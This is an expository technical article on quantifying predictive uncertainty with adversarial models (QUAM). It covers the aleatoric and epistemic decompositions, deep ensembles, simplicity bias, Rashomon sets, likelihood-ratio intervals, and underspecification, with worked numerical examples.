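# Adversarial Models for Quantifying Predictive Uncertainty in Machine Learning

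## What it means to be uncertain about a single prediction

Predictive uncertainty quantification assesses how far to trust a model's output on one particular input. Accuracy on a test set doesn't settle that, because it is an average over many inputs. *Aleatoric and Epistemic Uncertainty in Machine Learning* (Hüllermeier and Waegeman, 2019) gives the example of a patient who cares about the reliability of her own test result, not the test's average reliability. One way to probe a single prediction is to look for an adversarial model, which fits the training data about as well as the original model but predicts something clearly different at that input. *Quantification of Uncertainty with Adversarial Models* (Schweighofer, Aichberger and colleagues, 2023) introduced the concept and QUAM, a method of searching for such models.

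Their example is a classifier trained on pictures of cats and dogs that is given a picture of a lion. Suppose it returns "cat" with 99% confidence. A lion shares features with both the cats and the dogs in the training set, so a classifier that relies on different features could label the training pictures just as well and return "dog", also with 99% confidence. Nothing in the training data favours one classifier over the other. For an ordinary picture of a cat, however, other classifiers that fit the training data predict much the same thing as the original.

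A classifier outputs a *predictive distribution*, $p(y \mid x, w)$, which gives a probability for each possible class $y$ given the input $x$ and the model's parameters $w$ (for a neural network, its weights). For the lion, these probabilities are 0.99 for "cat" and 0.01 for "dog". They must sum to one, so this network cannot assign any probability to "neither". The *likelihood* of a model, $p(\mathcal{D} \mid w)$, is the probability it assigns to the labels in the training set $\mathcal{D}$. Most classifiers train by minimising the negative logarithm of the likelihood, so a low training loss means a high likelihood. A *prior*, $p(w)$, weights the models before any data come in. Bayes' rule multiplies each model's likelihood by its prior and rescales the products so that they sum to one. The result is the *posterior*, $p(w \mid \mathcal{D})$, which is how probable each model is given the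 training data.

If the "cat" classifier and the "dog" classifier have equal likelihoods and equal priors, their posteriors are equal. Each classifier's confidence about the lion does not affect its posterior, because the lion is not in $\mathcal{D}$.

### Randomness and ignorance

Hüllermeier and Waegeman use two examples to separate two sources of uncertainty. Before a coin flip, nobody can do better than giving heads a 50% chance. Somebody who knows no Swahili may also give 50% to each answer when asked whether "kichwa" means head or tail, but a dictionary removes that uncertainty by showing that it means head. *Aleatoric* uncertainty, as in the coin flip, comes from randomness in the outcome and remains even if the right model is known. *Epistemic* uncertainty, as in the Swahili question, comes from not knowing which model is right, and more data can reduce it. In a single forecast, the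 amount of one doesn't determine the amount of the other. A meteorologist can be quite sure that the chance of rain is 50%, or can put it at 20% based on very little data.

We can't infer epistemic uncertainty from a confident output. The 99% on the lion is calculated from one set of weights, while epistemic uncertainty depends on what other sets of weights would have predicted. The "dog" classifier also outputs 99%, and we can't tell from either output that the other classifier exists.

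Confident mistakes are easy to find. Hüllermeier and Waegeman reproduce two photographs that the image classifier EfficientNet mislabelled, one as "typewriter keyboard" with 83% certainty and the other as "stone wall" with 88%. Calibration helps by adjusting a model's confidence so that, for example, predictions made with 90% confidence are right 90% of the time, but it does so on data like the training data. Gillis and Trappenberg (2026) note in *Uncertainty quantification for trustworthy deep learning* that a calibrated model can still be confidently wrong once the inputs shift.

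The border between aleatoric and epistemic uncertainty depends on the modeller's choices. Two classes that overlap on a single feature may separate cleanly once the modeller adds another, which removes uncertainty that had looked aleatoric. Hüllermeier and Waegeman also count doubt about the choice of model class as epistemic. Schweighofer and colleagues exclude this doubt by assuming that the true model belongs to the chosen class, so that the only question is which member it is. This assumption fails for the lion, since no cat-and-dog classifier can label it correctly. Disagreement among such classifiers is a sign that something is wrong, but it can't reveal the correct answer.

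### Entropy, cross-entropy and KL divergence

To measure disagreement one needs a way of comparing distributions. The usual tools start from surprisal, $-\log p_i$, which is large when an event of low probability occurs. The *entropy* of a distribution $p$ is its average surprisal:

$$\mathrm{H}[p] = -\sum_i p_i \log p_i$$

The *cross-entropy* is the average surprisal when outcomes follow $p$ but one scores them with the probabilities of another distribution, $q$:

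$$\mathrm{CE}[p, q] = -\sum_i p_i \log q_i$$

The excess of cross-entropy over entropy is the *KL divergence* (for Kullback and Leibler). It is zero when the distributions are equal and positive otherwise:

$$D_{\mathrm{KL}}(p \,\|\, q) = \sum_i p_i \log \frac{p_i}{q_i} = \mathrm{CE}[p, q] - \mathrm{H}[p]$$

Take $p = (0.99, 0.01)$ for the "cat" classifier on the lion and $q = (0.01, 0.99)$ for the "dog" classifier. With natural logarithms, the entropy of $p$ is 0.056, against 0.693 for a fair coin, so on this measure the "cat" classifier is close to certain. The cross-entropy is 4.559 and the KL divergence 4.503. Almost all of the cross-entropy comes from the mismatch between the classifiers and almost none from hesitation inside either of them. (In general $D_{\mathrm{KL}}(p \,\|\, q)$ and $D_{\mathrm{KL}}(q \,\|\, p)$ differ. They coincide here only because the two distributions are mirror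 images.)

### Disagreement with the average, or with one given model

Schweighofer and colleagues distinguish two questions, (a) and (b), and explain them with an epidemic. The task is to predict the number of infected people at a later date from early case counts, without knowing the infection rate. Each date is a separate input. Question (a) is whether all the models with infection rates consistent with the early counts agree about a given date. One can trust any of them if they agree and none if they don't. Question (b) is whether the other plausible models agree with a particular one that somebody has already picked.

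The uncertainty of a prediction depends on the input, such as how many days ahead a model forecasts. In a hypothetical outbreak with 100 cases, daily growth rates of 10% and 12% are both consistent with the counts so far. After a week, the two models predict 195 and 221 cases, which may be close enough for planning. After 60 days, they predict about 30,000 and 90,000. The models and data are the same for both dates, but only the one-week forecast has much support.

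For question (a), the reference point is the average of all models weighted by their posterior, which statisticians call the Bayesian model average:

$$p(y \mid x, \mathcal{D}) = \int p(y \mid x, \tilde{w})\, p(\tilde{w} \mid \mathcal{D})\, d\tilde{w}$$

Its entropy is the total uncertainty, and it splits in two:

$$\mathrm{H}[p(y \mid x, \mathcal{D})] = \underbrace{\int \mathrm{H}[p(y \mid x, \tilde{w})]\, p(\tilde{w} \mid \mathcal{D})\, d\tilde{w}}_{\text{aleatoric}} + \underbrace{\int D_{\mathrm{KL}}\big(p(y \mid x, \tilde{w}) \,\|\, p(y \mid x, \mathcal{D})\big)\, p(\tilde{w} \mid \mathcal{D})\, d\tilde{w}}_{\text{epistemic}}$$

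The aleatoric term is the average uncertainty of the plausible models' individual predictions, and the epistemic term is how far those predictions are from their average.

For question (b), the reference point is the *reference model*, the given model $w$ whose prediction is under examination. Ideally one would measure its divergence from the true model. The true model is unknown, so Schweighofer and colleagues average over the candidates for it, again weighted by the posterior:

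$$\int \mathrm{CE}[p(y \mid x, w), p(y \mid x, \tilde{w})]\, p(\tilde{w} \mid \mathcal{D})\, d\tilde{w} = \underbrace{\mathrm{H}[p(y \mid x, w)]}_{\text{aleatoric}} + \underbrace{\int D_{\mathrm{KL}}\big(p(y \mid x, w) \,\|\, p(y \mid x, \tilde{w})\big)\, p(\tilde{w} \mid \mathcal{D})\, d\tilde{w}}_{\text{epistemic}}$$

The lion shows how far the two can differ. Pretend that only the "cat" and "dog" classifiers exist and that the "cat" classifier is the reference model. The epistemic terms then depend on how the posterior divides between them:

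| Posterior weight, "cat" / "dog" | Epistemic part of (a) | Epistemic part of (b) |
|---|---|---|
| 50% / 50% | 0.637 | 2.252 |
| 99% / 1% | 0.041 | 0.045 |
| 1% / 99% | 0.041 | 4.458 |

With weights of 1% and 99%, the plausible models nearly all agree, so (a) is close to zero, but the model in use disagrees with them, so (b) is large. This could easily happen with a downloaded, pre-trained model, a use that Schweighofer and colleagues have in mind. With the weights reversed, a dissenting model exists but has so little posterior weight that it barely affects either measure, which is why it matters how well an alternative is required to fit the data. With two classes, the epistemic part of (a) cannot exceed 0.693, while that of (b) has no upper limit.

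Question (a) is the older of the two and the standard one in the field. *On Information-Theoretic Measures of Predictive Uncertainty* (Schweighofer, Aichberger et al., 2024) later placed both in a grid of nine measures, all of which approximate the cross-entropy between the model that predicts and the true model. The measures differ in what makes the prediction and what stands in for the truth. One objection to (a) is that its stand-in is the average, which need not approach the true distribution and which sometimes no plausible model would produce. In the lion example with equal weights, the average is 50/50, which neither classifier predicts. The average often works well for neural networks, so the objection matters less in practice. But where a task depends on which model predicts, the paper's experiments favoured a measure matched to that model, which for a single given model points towards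 (b).

### Why retraining can miss the disagreement

Nobody can compute these integrals exactly for a network of realistic size, so practitioners estimate them from a limited number of models. The most common way to get the models is a *deep ensemble*. Lakshminarayanan, Pritzel and Blundell (2016), in *Simple and Scalable Predictive Uncertainty Estimation using Deep Ensembles*, train several copies of a network (five by default) on the full training set, each with different random starting weights and a different order of examples, and average their predicted probabilities. The entropy of this averaged prediction minus the average entropy of the individual predictions estimates the epistemic part of (a). *MC dropout* needs only one network. Dropout switches off a random subset of hidden units at each training step, and Gal and Ghahramani (2016) proposed leaving it on at prediction time, so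 that repeated passes over one input give varying outputs, whose spread is the uncertainty estimate.

MC dropout takes little compute, but the networks it samples all stay close to a single solution, and Gillis and Trappenberg report that it tends to understate epistemic uncertainty, especially far from the training data. They describe deep ensembles as the de facto gold standard because separately trained networks usually end up with quite different weights.

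But networks with different weights can still make the same predictions. Gradient descent, the procedure that trains the networks, adjusts the weights in whatever direction reduces the error fastest. Features that correlate strongly with the label give the fastest reduction, so repeated runs learn the same ones first. In *The Pitfalls of Simplicity Bias in Neural Networks*, Shah, Tamuly and colleagues (2020) joined handwritten digits to photographs, a zero with a car for one class and a one with a truck for the other. The trained networks relied on the digit alone, though the photograph is almost fully predictive too. Ordinary training did not produce a network that relied on the photograph, which would fit nearly as well but give the opposite answer on a zero joined to a truck.

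Experiments on synthetic data tested ensembles directly. One dataset had a single simple but noisy feature alongside several complex, noiseless ones. Every network learned the noisy feature and misclassified the same examples, so ensembles of 3, 5 and 10 left test accuracy at 75%. When all the features were equally simple, different networks learned different ones, and ensembles of 5 and 10 improved accuracy by roughly 15% and 20%. So retraining does produce networks that disagree when the competing explanations are about equally easy to learn. These datasets were built to show the effect, but *Simplicity Bias in 1-Hidden Layer Neural Networks* (Morwani, Batra and colleagues, 2023) reports a related effect in models trained on real image datasets, which depended on only a low-dimensional projection of the input.

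In a small example, Schweighofer and colleagues drew 21 training points from each of three clusters in the plane and asked for the class of a new point away from all three. Neither 50 separately trained networks nor 1,000 dropout passes ever predicted one particular class for that point, although models that predict it fit the training data well. Hamiltonian Monte Carlo, a slow sampling method that researchers treat as close to ground truth, found models that predicted it.

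Ensembles can also fail for reasons unrelated to simple features. In *Do Deep Ensembles Actually Capture Uncertainty in Graph Neural Networks?*, Vieira, Ribeiro and Borovitskiy (2026) studied networks that operate on graphs such as molecules or road maps. Across eight datasets, the members of an ensemble barely disagreed, even though their weights differed. On classification tasks, the ensemble assigned less than 1% more probability to the correct labels than a single network did, compared with roughly 20% more in computer vision. Vieira et al. attribute the agreement to how these networks smooth predictions between neighbouring nodes.

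*Deep Ensembles for Epistemic Uncertainty* (2025) splits the variation between trained models into a part due to the sample of data and a part due to randomness in training. The training part, which ensembles capture, appears to be larger. That is a good reason to use ensembles, but it concerns only the models that training produces, and these can all leave out the same alternative, as the digit-reading networks show.

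### Other uses of "adversarial"

An *adversarial model* is made by changing a network's weights while keeping the input fixed and the fit to the training data about as good as before. The word "adversarial" has other established meanings in machine learning. An *adversarial example* is an input, such as an image, altered so slightly that a person sees no difference but a fixed network misclassifies it. *Adversarial training* adds such inputs to the training set to make a network more robust, and is an optional step in the original recipe for deep ensembles. A *generative adversarial network* is a pair of networks trained against each other, in which one produces artificial data and the other classifies data as real or artificial.

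## When an alternative model counts as fitting the data

An adversarial model fits the training data about as well as the reference model does. The *slack* is how much worse its fit is allowed to be, and the models within that limit make up the *plausible set*. If the slack is large enough, some model in the set will contradict almost any prediction. Researchers measure slack on several scales, and a value that is strict on one scale can be very loose on another.

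### The competing definitions

Schweighofer and colleagues measure fit by the posterior. They fix a tolerance $\gamma > 0$ and a minimum disagreement $\Lambda > 0$. A model $\tilde{w}$ is then adversarial to the reference model $w$ at the input $x$ if

$$|\log p(w \mid \mathcal{D}) - \log p(\tilde{w} \mid \mathcal{D})| \le \gamma \quad \text{and} \quad D\big(p(y \mid x, w),\, p(y \mid x, \tilde{w})\big) \ge \Lambda,$$

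where $D$ is a measure of difference such as the KL divergence. Read literally, the absolute value also disqualifies a model whose posterior is much higher than the reference model's. The search itself enforces only the lower limit, which makes more sense, since a dissenting model that fits better is an even stronger reason for doubt.

Löhr, Mohr and colleagues (2025), in *Credal Prediction based on Relative Likelihood*, leave out the prior and compare each model with the best one in its class. The *relative likelihood* of a model is

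$$r(w) = \frac{p(\mathcal{D} \mid w)}{\max_{w'} p(\mathcal{D} \mid w')},$$

a number between 0 and 1. The plausible set contains every model with $r(w) \ge \alpha$, for a threshold $\alpha$ that the user picks. Lowering $\alpha$ can add models but never removes any.

Their example is a coin that lands heads six times in ten tosses. A model of the coin is a single number $\theta$, the chance of heads, and its likelihood is $\theta^6(1-\theta)^4$, which is highest at $\theta = 0.6$. A fair coin has a relative likelihood of $0.5^{10} / (0.6^6 \times 0.4^4) = 0.82$. At a threshold of 0.9, the models that fit the data have $\theta$ between about 0.53 and 0.67, so the fair coin is excluded. Lowering the threshold to 0.8 widens the range to about 0.49 to 0.70, which includes the fair coin.

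The coin in this example was fair, so the stricter threshold rejected the true model, as it often would. In ten tosses of a fair coin, a threshold of 0.9 keeps the fair-coin model only if exactly five heads come up, which has a probability of 25%. A threshold of 0.8 also keeps it after four or six heads, which raises the probability to 66%. However, the lower threshold also gives a wider range of answers.

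Research on *predictive multiplicity*, which studies conflicting predictions from models that perform about equally well, usually counts mistakes instead. Marx, Calmon and Ustun (2020), in *Predictive Multiplicity in Classification*, start from a baseline classifier $h_0$ with the lowest training error they can find. Its *ε-level set* contains every classifier in the same class whose error rate $\hat{R}$ on the training data is at most $\varepsilon$ higher:

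$$S_\varepsilon(h_0) = \{h : \hat{R}(h) \le \hat{R}(h_0) + \varepsilon\}$$

Many papers call such a set a *Rashomon set*, a name the statistician Leo Breiman took from the film in which witnesses give conflicting accounts of the same events. Definitions vary slightly. *Model Selection and Averaging* (2026) uses a proportional tolerance, under which a model qualifies if its expected loss is at most $1 + \varepsilon$ times the lowest.

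Error rates and likelihoods can rank the same models very differently. Suppose one classifier assigns 99% probability to the correct label of each of 100 pictures, and a second assigns 60%. Neither makes a mistake, so the second belongs to the level set even at $\varepsilon = 0$, but its likelihood is lower than the first's by a factor of about $10^{22}$. A third classifier matches the first on 99 pictures but assigns 49% to the correct label of the last and misclassifies it. Its likelihood is still about half that of the first.

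### Converting between the scales

Training software normally reports the mean loss, which for most classifiers is the negative log-likelihood divided by the number of examples, $N$. If an alternative's mean loss is higher by $\gamma$, its total log-likelihood is lower by $N\gamma$, and its likelihood relative to the reference model is

$$e^{-N\gamma}.$$

For the coin, the fair model's mean loss per toss is 0.020 higher than the best model's. If 1,000 tosses gave 600 heads, this gap would be the same, but the relative likelihood of a fair coin would fall from 0.82 to about $2 \times 10^{-9}$. A fixed slack in mean loss therefore admits models with lower and lower relative likelihood as the dataset grows.

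QUAM's definition and algorithm use $\gamma$ on different scales. In the definition, $\gamma$ limits the drop in log posterior, which adds up over the whole dataset, whereas in the algorithm it limits the rise in mean training loss. The MNIST dataset of handwritten digits has 60,000 training images, so the two readings differ there by a factor of 60,000, leaving the prior aside. The table converts some possible tolerances. The slack of 0.001 is only an illustration.

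| Tolerance | Drop in total log-likelihood | Relative likelihood | Rise in mean loss over 60,000 images |
|---|---|---|---|
| Threshold α = 0.9 | 0.105 | 0.9 | 0.0000018 |
| Threshold α = 0.8 | 0.223 | 0.8 | 0.0000037 |
| Usual 95% likelihood-ratio cutoff | 1.92 | 0.147 | 0.000032 |
| Slack of 0.001 in mean loss | 60 | $e^{-60} \approx 9 \times 10^{-27}$ | 0.001 |

A drop of 1.92 in log-likelihood is tiny for a dataset of this size. Lowering the probability of the correct label from 99% to 14.5% on a single image is enough to cause it. A drop of 60 corresponds to lowering that probability from 99% to 1% on about 13 images. Few people would call a network worse because of 13 images in a training set of 60,000 (0.02%), but the original's likelihood is about $10^{26}$ times the alternative's.

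So "equally good" can mean two things. It can mean that nobody would notice the difference in performance, and a slack of 0.001 in mean loss easily meets that standard. Or it can mean that the data give hardly any reason to prefer one model to the other, which that slack fails by 26 orders of magnitude. An adversarial model found with the looser tolerance shows that a practically equivalent network disagrees. It doesn't show that the disagreeing network is a serious candidate for the truth, and under an unmodified posterior it would get almost no weight. (QUAM softens the posterior with a temperature setting.)

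The factor of $10^{26}$ may be unreliable because it assumes that the examples are independent and that the true model belongs to the class. A large network may also reach a lower training loss by memorising labels.

A classifier that does slightly worse on the training set may do better in deployment, so Marx and colleagues recommend a tolerance $\varepsilon$ large enough that the level set probably contains the classifier that will do best there. One can estimate $\varepsilon$ from confidence intervals for performance on new data. *On Arbitrary Predictions from Equally Valid Models* (2025) applies a rule of this kind to 50 models for each combination of dataset and architecture. It starts from the lowest error rate among the 50 and widens the tolerance until the confidence intervals of two models' error rates no longer overlap. Under this rule, the tolerance shrinks as the test set grows.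 The 95% intervals around error rates of 1.0% and 1.2% overlap with 10,000 test images but not with a million.

Random variation in training is another reason for some tolerance. The *seed* is a number that sets a training run's random choices, such as the starting weights. *Accounting for Underspecification in Statistical Claims of Model Superiority* (2025) points out that the same model trained with two seeds can show a statistically significant difference in performance. A gap of that size between two different models is therefore weak evidence that one method is better. Based on simulations, the paper sets a stricter standard for such claims in medical imaging to account for this variation.

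A wider tolerance lowers the average accuracy of the models that count as fitting the data. *Be Intentional About Fairness!* (2025) proves that, for small $\varepsilon$ and a growing dataset, the average accuracy in a Rashomon set approaches the best possible accuracy minus $\varepsilon$. Most members are nearly $\varepsilon$ less accurate than the best model, because such models far outnumber the nearly optimal ones. If $\varepsilon$ is 1%, a randomly chosen member will typically be about 1% less accurate than the best model.

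### Where the 95% cutoff comes from

The cutoff of 1.92 rests on a theorem that Samuel Wilks proved in 1938. Suppose one wants to know whether $c$ could be the true value of a prediction at the input $x$, such as the true probability of "cat". Find the highest log-likelihood that any model in the class achieves, then the highest among models that predict exactly $c$ at $x$. Twice the difference is the likelihood-ratio statistic:

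$$T(c) = 2\left[\max_{w} \log p(\mathcal{D} \mid w) - \max_{w:\, f_w(x) = c} \log p(\mathcal{D} \mid w)\right]$$

Here $f_w(x)$ is the prediction of model $w$. If $c$ is the true value and the dataset is large, then by Wilks' theorem $T(c)$ approximately follows the same distribution as the square of a standard normal variable (chi-squared with one degree of freedom). Such a square has a 5% chance of exceeding $1.96^2 = 3.84$. So the set of all $c$ with $T(c) \le 3.84$, which is a log-likelihood drop of at most 1.92, contains the true value in about 95% of datasets.

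The theorem holds because, with plenty of data, the log-likelihood near its peak is approximately an upside-down parabola. The drop in log-likelihood from the peak to the true value is then half the squared distance between them, measured in standard errors, and that distance is approximately standard normal. There is only one degree of freedom, however many weights the model has, because $f_w(x) = c$ is a single constraint.

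For six heads in ten tosses, the cutoff gives a range of about 0.30 to 0.85. The approximation is imperfect with so few tosses, and for a fair coin the range contains the true value 89% of the time instead of 95%. By the same theorem, a threshold of $\alpha = 0.9$ corresponds to a confidence level of only about 35% in large samples, and $\alpha = 0.8$ to about 50%.

Modern networks often have more weights than training examples, in which case the parabola argument may not hold. The likelihood may be flat in many directions, so that it has no single peak and more data need not bring the estimated weights closer to the true ones. Sluijterman, Cator and Heskes (2023), in *Likelihood-ratio-based confidence intervals for neural networks*, prove a version of the theorem under weaker assumptions. The fitted weights must still approach the true ones at a certain rate, but the log-likelihood has to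 curve properly in only one direction, which must change the prediction at $x$. They acknowledge that they can't prove these assumptions hold in practice. In the extreme case, the network can predict any $c$ without lowering the likelihood. $T(c)$ is then zero everywhere and the interval covers every possible answer, which is safe but uninformative.

Choosing a benchmark for relative likelihood is also difficult, because a network that can memorise its training set can push its loss close to zero. Compared with such a network, a reference model that stopped training at a mean loss of 0.01 on 60,000 images would have a relative likelihood of about $e^{-600}$, and would fall outside its own plausible set at any sensible threshold. Löhr and colleagues avoid this by training a network with settings known to work well and treating it as the best. QUAM compares alternatives directly with the reference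 model. Both benchmarks depend on when somebody chose to stop training, and the coverage given by Wilks' theorem no longer follows automatically.

### Can a flexible network predict anything?

The extreme case for Wilks' theorem leads to the main objection to the whole approach. Suppose somebody wants a cat-and-dog classifier to label a particular picture of a cat as a dog. They can add the picture to the training set with the label "dog" and retrain. A network with enough weights will fit the extra example along with the others, so it fits the original data as well as before. The same trick works for any new picture and either label. If every such network counted as plausible, all new predictions would be equally uncertain, whether the picture showed a lion or an ordinary cat. Testing on held-out pictures wouldn't expose the trick, because the network would still get those pictures right.

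One reply is that the prior makes exceptions expensive. A small example shows how far this goes. Let a model predict $w_1 x_1 + w_2 x_2$, and suppose that $x_2 = 0$ in every training example. The data may determine $w_1$ well, but every value of $w_2$ fits them equally. A normal prior on $w_2$ with mean 0 and standard deviation $\tau$ lowers the log posterior by $w_2^2 / 2\tau^2$. Starting from $w_2 = 0$, a slack of $\gamma$ in log posterior then allows $w_2$ to move by at most $\tau\sqrt{2\gamma}$, and the prediction at a new input by

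$$\tau\sqrt{2\gamma}\;|x_2|.$$

Changing $w_2$ doesn't affect the prediction at an input that resembles the training data ($x_2 = 0$). The prediction can change more at inputs further from the data, but the prior limits how much. This answers the objection, at least for this model. But halving $\tau$ halves the range of possible predictions, and the data give no information about what $\tau$ should be.

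In neural networks, too, a penalty on large weights acts as a prior, restricting how easily a network can change one prediction without disturbing the others. Sluijterman and colleagues trained a classifier on 60 points in two widely separated groups and found that a penalty ten times stronger gave narrower confidence intervals. They warn that too strong a penalty can exclude the true model and make the intervals wrong. QUAM's definition includes the prior, but its algorithm applies the tolerance only to the training loss. The optimiser's settings separately push the weights towards small values.

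Another reply is to limit how the weights may change. Schweighofer and colleagues mention keeping the change small, or changing only the last layer, which turns the features that earlier layers extract into class probabilities. If a new cat has exactly the same features as a training cat, no last layer can give them different predictions. In their experiments on ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs, changing only the last layer left 1.3 million of the network's 21.5 million weights free to move. In *Efficient Credal Prediction through Decalibration*, Hofman, Löhr and colleagues (2026) add only one constant to each class's score. Because these few constants are the same for every input, they can't be used to make an exception for a single picture.

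These limits can also hide genuine alternatives. Networks trained on digits joined to photographs learned to rely on the digit alone. If their features contain no information about the photograph, a search over only the last layer will miss models that use it. Schweighofer and colleagues justify their restriction with earlier evidence that ImageNet classifiers usually learn the relevant features, even when their predictions rely on spurious ones. This is a reasonable defence for ImageNet, but each new kind of network needs its own evidence.

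Sluijterman and colleagues give a third reply, which is to count only the networks that a given training process can reach with its particular architecture, optimiser, training time and penalties. This excludes contrived networks that training would never find. But nobody can list the reachable networks, and "reachable" is hard to define. If it means reachable by ordinary training on the original data, the plausible set contains little more than what an ensemble samples, and on the digit-and-photograph task every network would rely on the digit. Their own method, DeepLR, allows more networks. It retrains a copy of the network with the new input added under a chosen label, which is very close to the trick behind the objection.

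The results count against the objection in its general form. DeepLR's intervals were extremely narrow for ordinary handwritten zeros and ones, but in a two-dimensional example they covered the full range from 0 to 1 far from the data. With limited training and the new input weighted like a single example, the network did not fit just any label assigned to that input. The experiments were small, though, and some ordinary photographs of planes and cars also got uncertain predictions.

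Each reply makes the exception harder to fit, and how much harder depends on the chosen penalty, the weights allowed to change, or the training process. Comparing two inputs under the same choices is therefore safer than relying on the absolute result for one. If contradicting the "cat" label raises the training loss far more for an ordinary cat than for a lion, that difference is informative even when the cutoff between plausible and implausible is somewhat arbitrary.

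### How much identical training runs leave open

Even if we count only the networks that ordinary training produces, their predictions still differ on many inputs. In *Underspecification Presents Challenges for Credibility in Modern Machine Learning*, D'Amour, Heller and colleagues (2020) call a training pipeline *underspecified* when it can return many models that do equally well on held-out data from the training distribution. These models may behave differently on data from other distributions, in which case arbitrary details of training determine which behaviour the user gets.

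This can happen in small models too. D'Amour and colleagues simulated an epidemic with a standard model that has two unknowns, the transmission rate $\beta$ and the average number of days $D$ that a person stays infectious. Early case counts determine only the growth rate, $\beta - 1/D$. This rate is 0.1 per day for a disease with $\beta = 0.2$ and $D = 10$, and also for one with $\beta = 0.6$ and $D = 2$. Under the model's equations, the share of the population infected at once peaks at about 15% for the first disease and 1.5% for the second. Because their early growth rates are equal, no tolerance on early data, however strict, can separate the two. In the simulations, the forecast depended on the starting value of $D$ used in fitting.

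The team trained 50 copies of ResNet-50, a standard image classifier at the time, on ImageNet with different random seeds. The copies had almost identical accuracy on ordinary test images, with a mean of 75.9% and a standard deviation of 0.1 percentage points. On heavily pixelated versions of the images, the mean was 19.7% and the standard deviation was 2.4 points. Chance variation over 50,000 test images would account for only about 0.2 points of that spread. Accuracy on ordinary images did not reliably predict which copies would be more accurate on pixelated ones.

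The copies also disagreed about individual images, with two of them giving different labels to 16.0% of ordinary test images on average. The image collection ObjectNet shows objects from some of the same classes in unusual settings. For the shared classes, disagreement was 24.5% on ordinary test images and 50.9% on ObjectNet. Some of this increase is unsurprising, since accuracy on ObjectNet was only 26% and two copies can be wrong in different ways. Copies of a larger network, pre-trained on far more images, disagreed less, but their disagreement on the shared classes still rose from 9.4% on ordinary test images to 25.3% on ObjectNet.

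Medical and language models gave similar results. Ten networks that detect eye disease in retinal photographs differed only in the random start of their final training stage. Their accuracy varied more on a camera type absent from the training data than on the standard test set. Two of them had nearly the same calibration on familiar cameras but clearly differed on the new one. Versions of the language model BERT scored about equally well at judging whether two sentences mean the same thing, but their reliance on gender stereotypes about occupations varied widely. The correlation between their judgments and the real share of women in each occupation ranged from 0.3 to 0.7.

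D'Amour and colleagues describe retraining as a conservative check, because it samples only some of the models that would do equally well. If runs with different random seeds disagree on a prediction, the data and the training process don't determine it. Agreement between runs proves much less, since they may all be biased toward simple features.

Later work suggests that scale narrows some of these differences. Fehlauer, Mahowald and Pimentel (2025), in *Convergence and Divergence of Language Models under Different Random Seeds*, trained models with different seeds and measured the average KL divergence between their predictions of the next token (a word or part of one). After an initial phase, the predictions converged sharply and then diverged. They then slowly converged again, faster in larger models and not at all in smaller ones. Predictions converged faster and more reliably for frequent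 tokens and function words than for rare tokens and content words.

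## How far fitting models can move a prediction

The *prediction range* and the posterior average of disagreement both describe how much the models in a plausible set disagree about an input. The range runs from the lowest value that any of them predicts to the highest. The average is the epistemic term in questions (a) and (b). One model with low posterior probability and a very different prediction can make the range very wide and leave the average close to zero.

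Suppose 1,000 models with equal priors fit the data equally well, and each estimates a patient's risk of a disease. If 999 put the risk at 5% and one puts it at 95%, the predictions range from 5% to 95%, but their average is 5.09%. The epistemic part of (a) is 0.0026, out of a possible 0.693. With one of the 999 as the reference model, the epistemic part of (b) is 0.0027.

The model whose prediction differs has little weight only because there are more of the others. It fits the data as well as any of them, so a smaller slack would not exclude it.

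### Range or average

The average suits somebody who has to act on a probability. For example, a doctor who minimises expected loss needs the averaged risk, and the difference between 5% and 5.09% will hardly ever change a treatment. The average also changes smoothly as a model's fit gets worse, whereas the range fully includes a model just inside the slack and excludes one just outside it.

The main argument for the range is that the weights behind the average can be arbitrary. If 900 of the 999 agreeing models are near-copies and are dropped from the class, the dissenter's weight rises from 0.1% to 1%, even though the data and the range stay the same. Shaker and Hüllermeier (2021), in *Ensemble-Based Uncertainty Quantification*, trace the interest in sets of distributions to a related complaint, that a "non-informative" prior is a poor model of ignorance. They contrast a Bayesian learner,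 which holds one distribution over models, with a Levi agent (named after the decision theorist Isaac Levi), which keeps a set of such distributions without committing to any of them. The Levi agent's prediction is a *credal set*, a set of probability distributions over the possible outcomes.

One proposed measure of epistemic uncertainty is the highest entropy in such a set minus the lowest. For the patient, this difference is zero because risks of 5% and 95% have the same entropy, even though the models strongly disagree. Most definitions avoid this problem by including all mixtures of the set's members. A 50/50 mixture of the two predictions has the maximum entropy, which raises the difference to 0.495.

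If the question is whether the data rule out the opposite answer, the range is the relevant quantity, and a single adversarial model is direct evidence about it. (QUAM uses the adversarial models it finds to estimate the average instead.)

### An exact range for linear regression

For linear regression, a short derivation gives the range exactly. Let the model be $y = Xw + \text{noise}$, where each row of $X$ holds the features of one training example and the noise is normal with a known standard deviation $\sigma$. The least-squares fit $\hat w$ has the highest likelihood. Its residuals are orthogonal to the columns of $X$, so moving the weights to $\hat w + d$ lowers the log-likelihood by exactly

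$$\frac{d^\top X^\top X\, d}{2\sigma^2}.$$

With a slack of $\Gamma$ in log-likelihood, the plausible set contains every $d$ with $d^\top X^\top X d \le 2\sigma^2\Gamma$. This is an ellipsoid centred on the fit. The prediction at a new input $x_0$ changes by $x_0^\top d$, and by the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality

$$x_0^\top d \le \sqrt{x_0^\top (X^\top X)^{-1} x_0}\;\sqrt{d^\top X^\top X\, d} \le \sigma\sqrt{2\Gamma\; x_0^\top (X^\top X)^{-1} x_0}.$$

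A step in the direction $(X^\top X)^{-1}x_0$ reaches this limit, so the right-hand side is the half-width of the range. The half-width grows with the square root of the slack. The term $x_0^\top (X^\top X)^{-1} x_0$ depends only on where $x_0$ lies relative to the training inputs, and it is at most $1/k$ if $x_0$ occurs $k$ times in the training data.

Take a line with an intercept, fitted to 11 evenly spaced points on $[-1, 1]$. Here $X^\top X$ is diagonal with entries 11 and 4.4, and the half-width at $x$ is

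$$\sigma\sqrt{2\Gamma\left(\frac{1}{11} + \frac{x^2}{4.4}\right)}.$$

With $\Gamma = 1.92$, this is $0.59\sigma$ at $x = 0$ and $4.7\sigma$ at $x = 5$. With the same data and slack, the range is eight times as wide at $x = 5$.

This range is also the ordinary 95% confidence interval for the line's value at $x_0$, because it extends $\sqrt{2 \times 1.92} = 1.96$ standard errors to either side of the fitted value. The standard error is $\sigma\sqrt{x_0^\top (X^\top X)^{-1} x_0}$. Wilks' theorem holds exactly here because the log-likelihood is a parabola. The 95% applies to one input chosen in advance. The chance that the ranges for all inputs contain the true values simultaneously is about 85% for a line, and lower for models with more coefficients.

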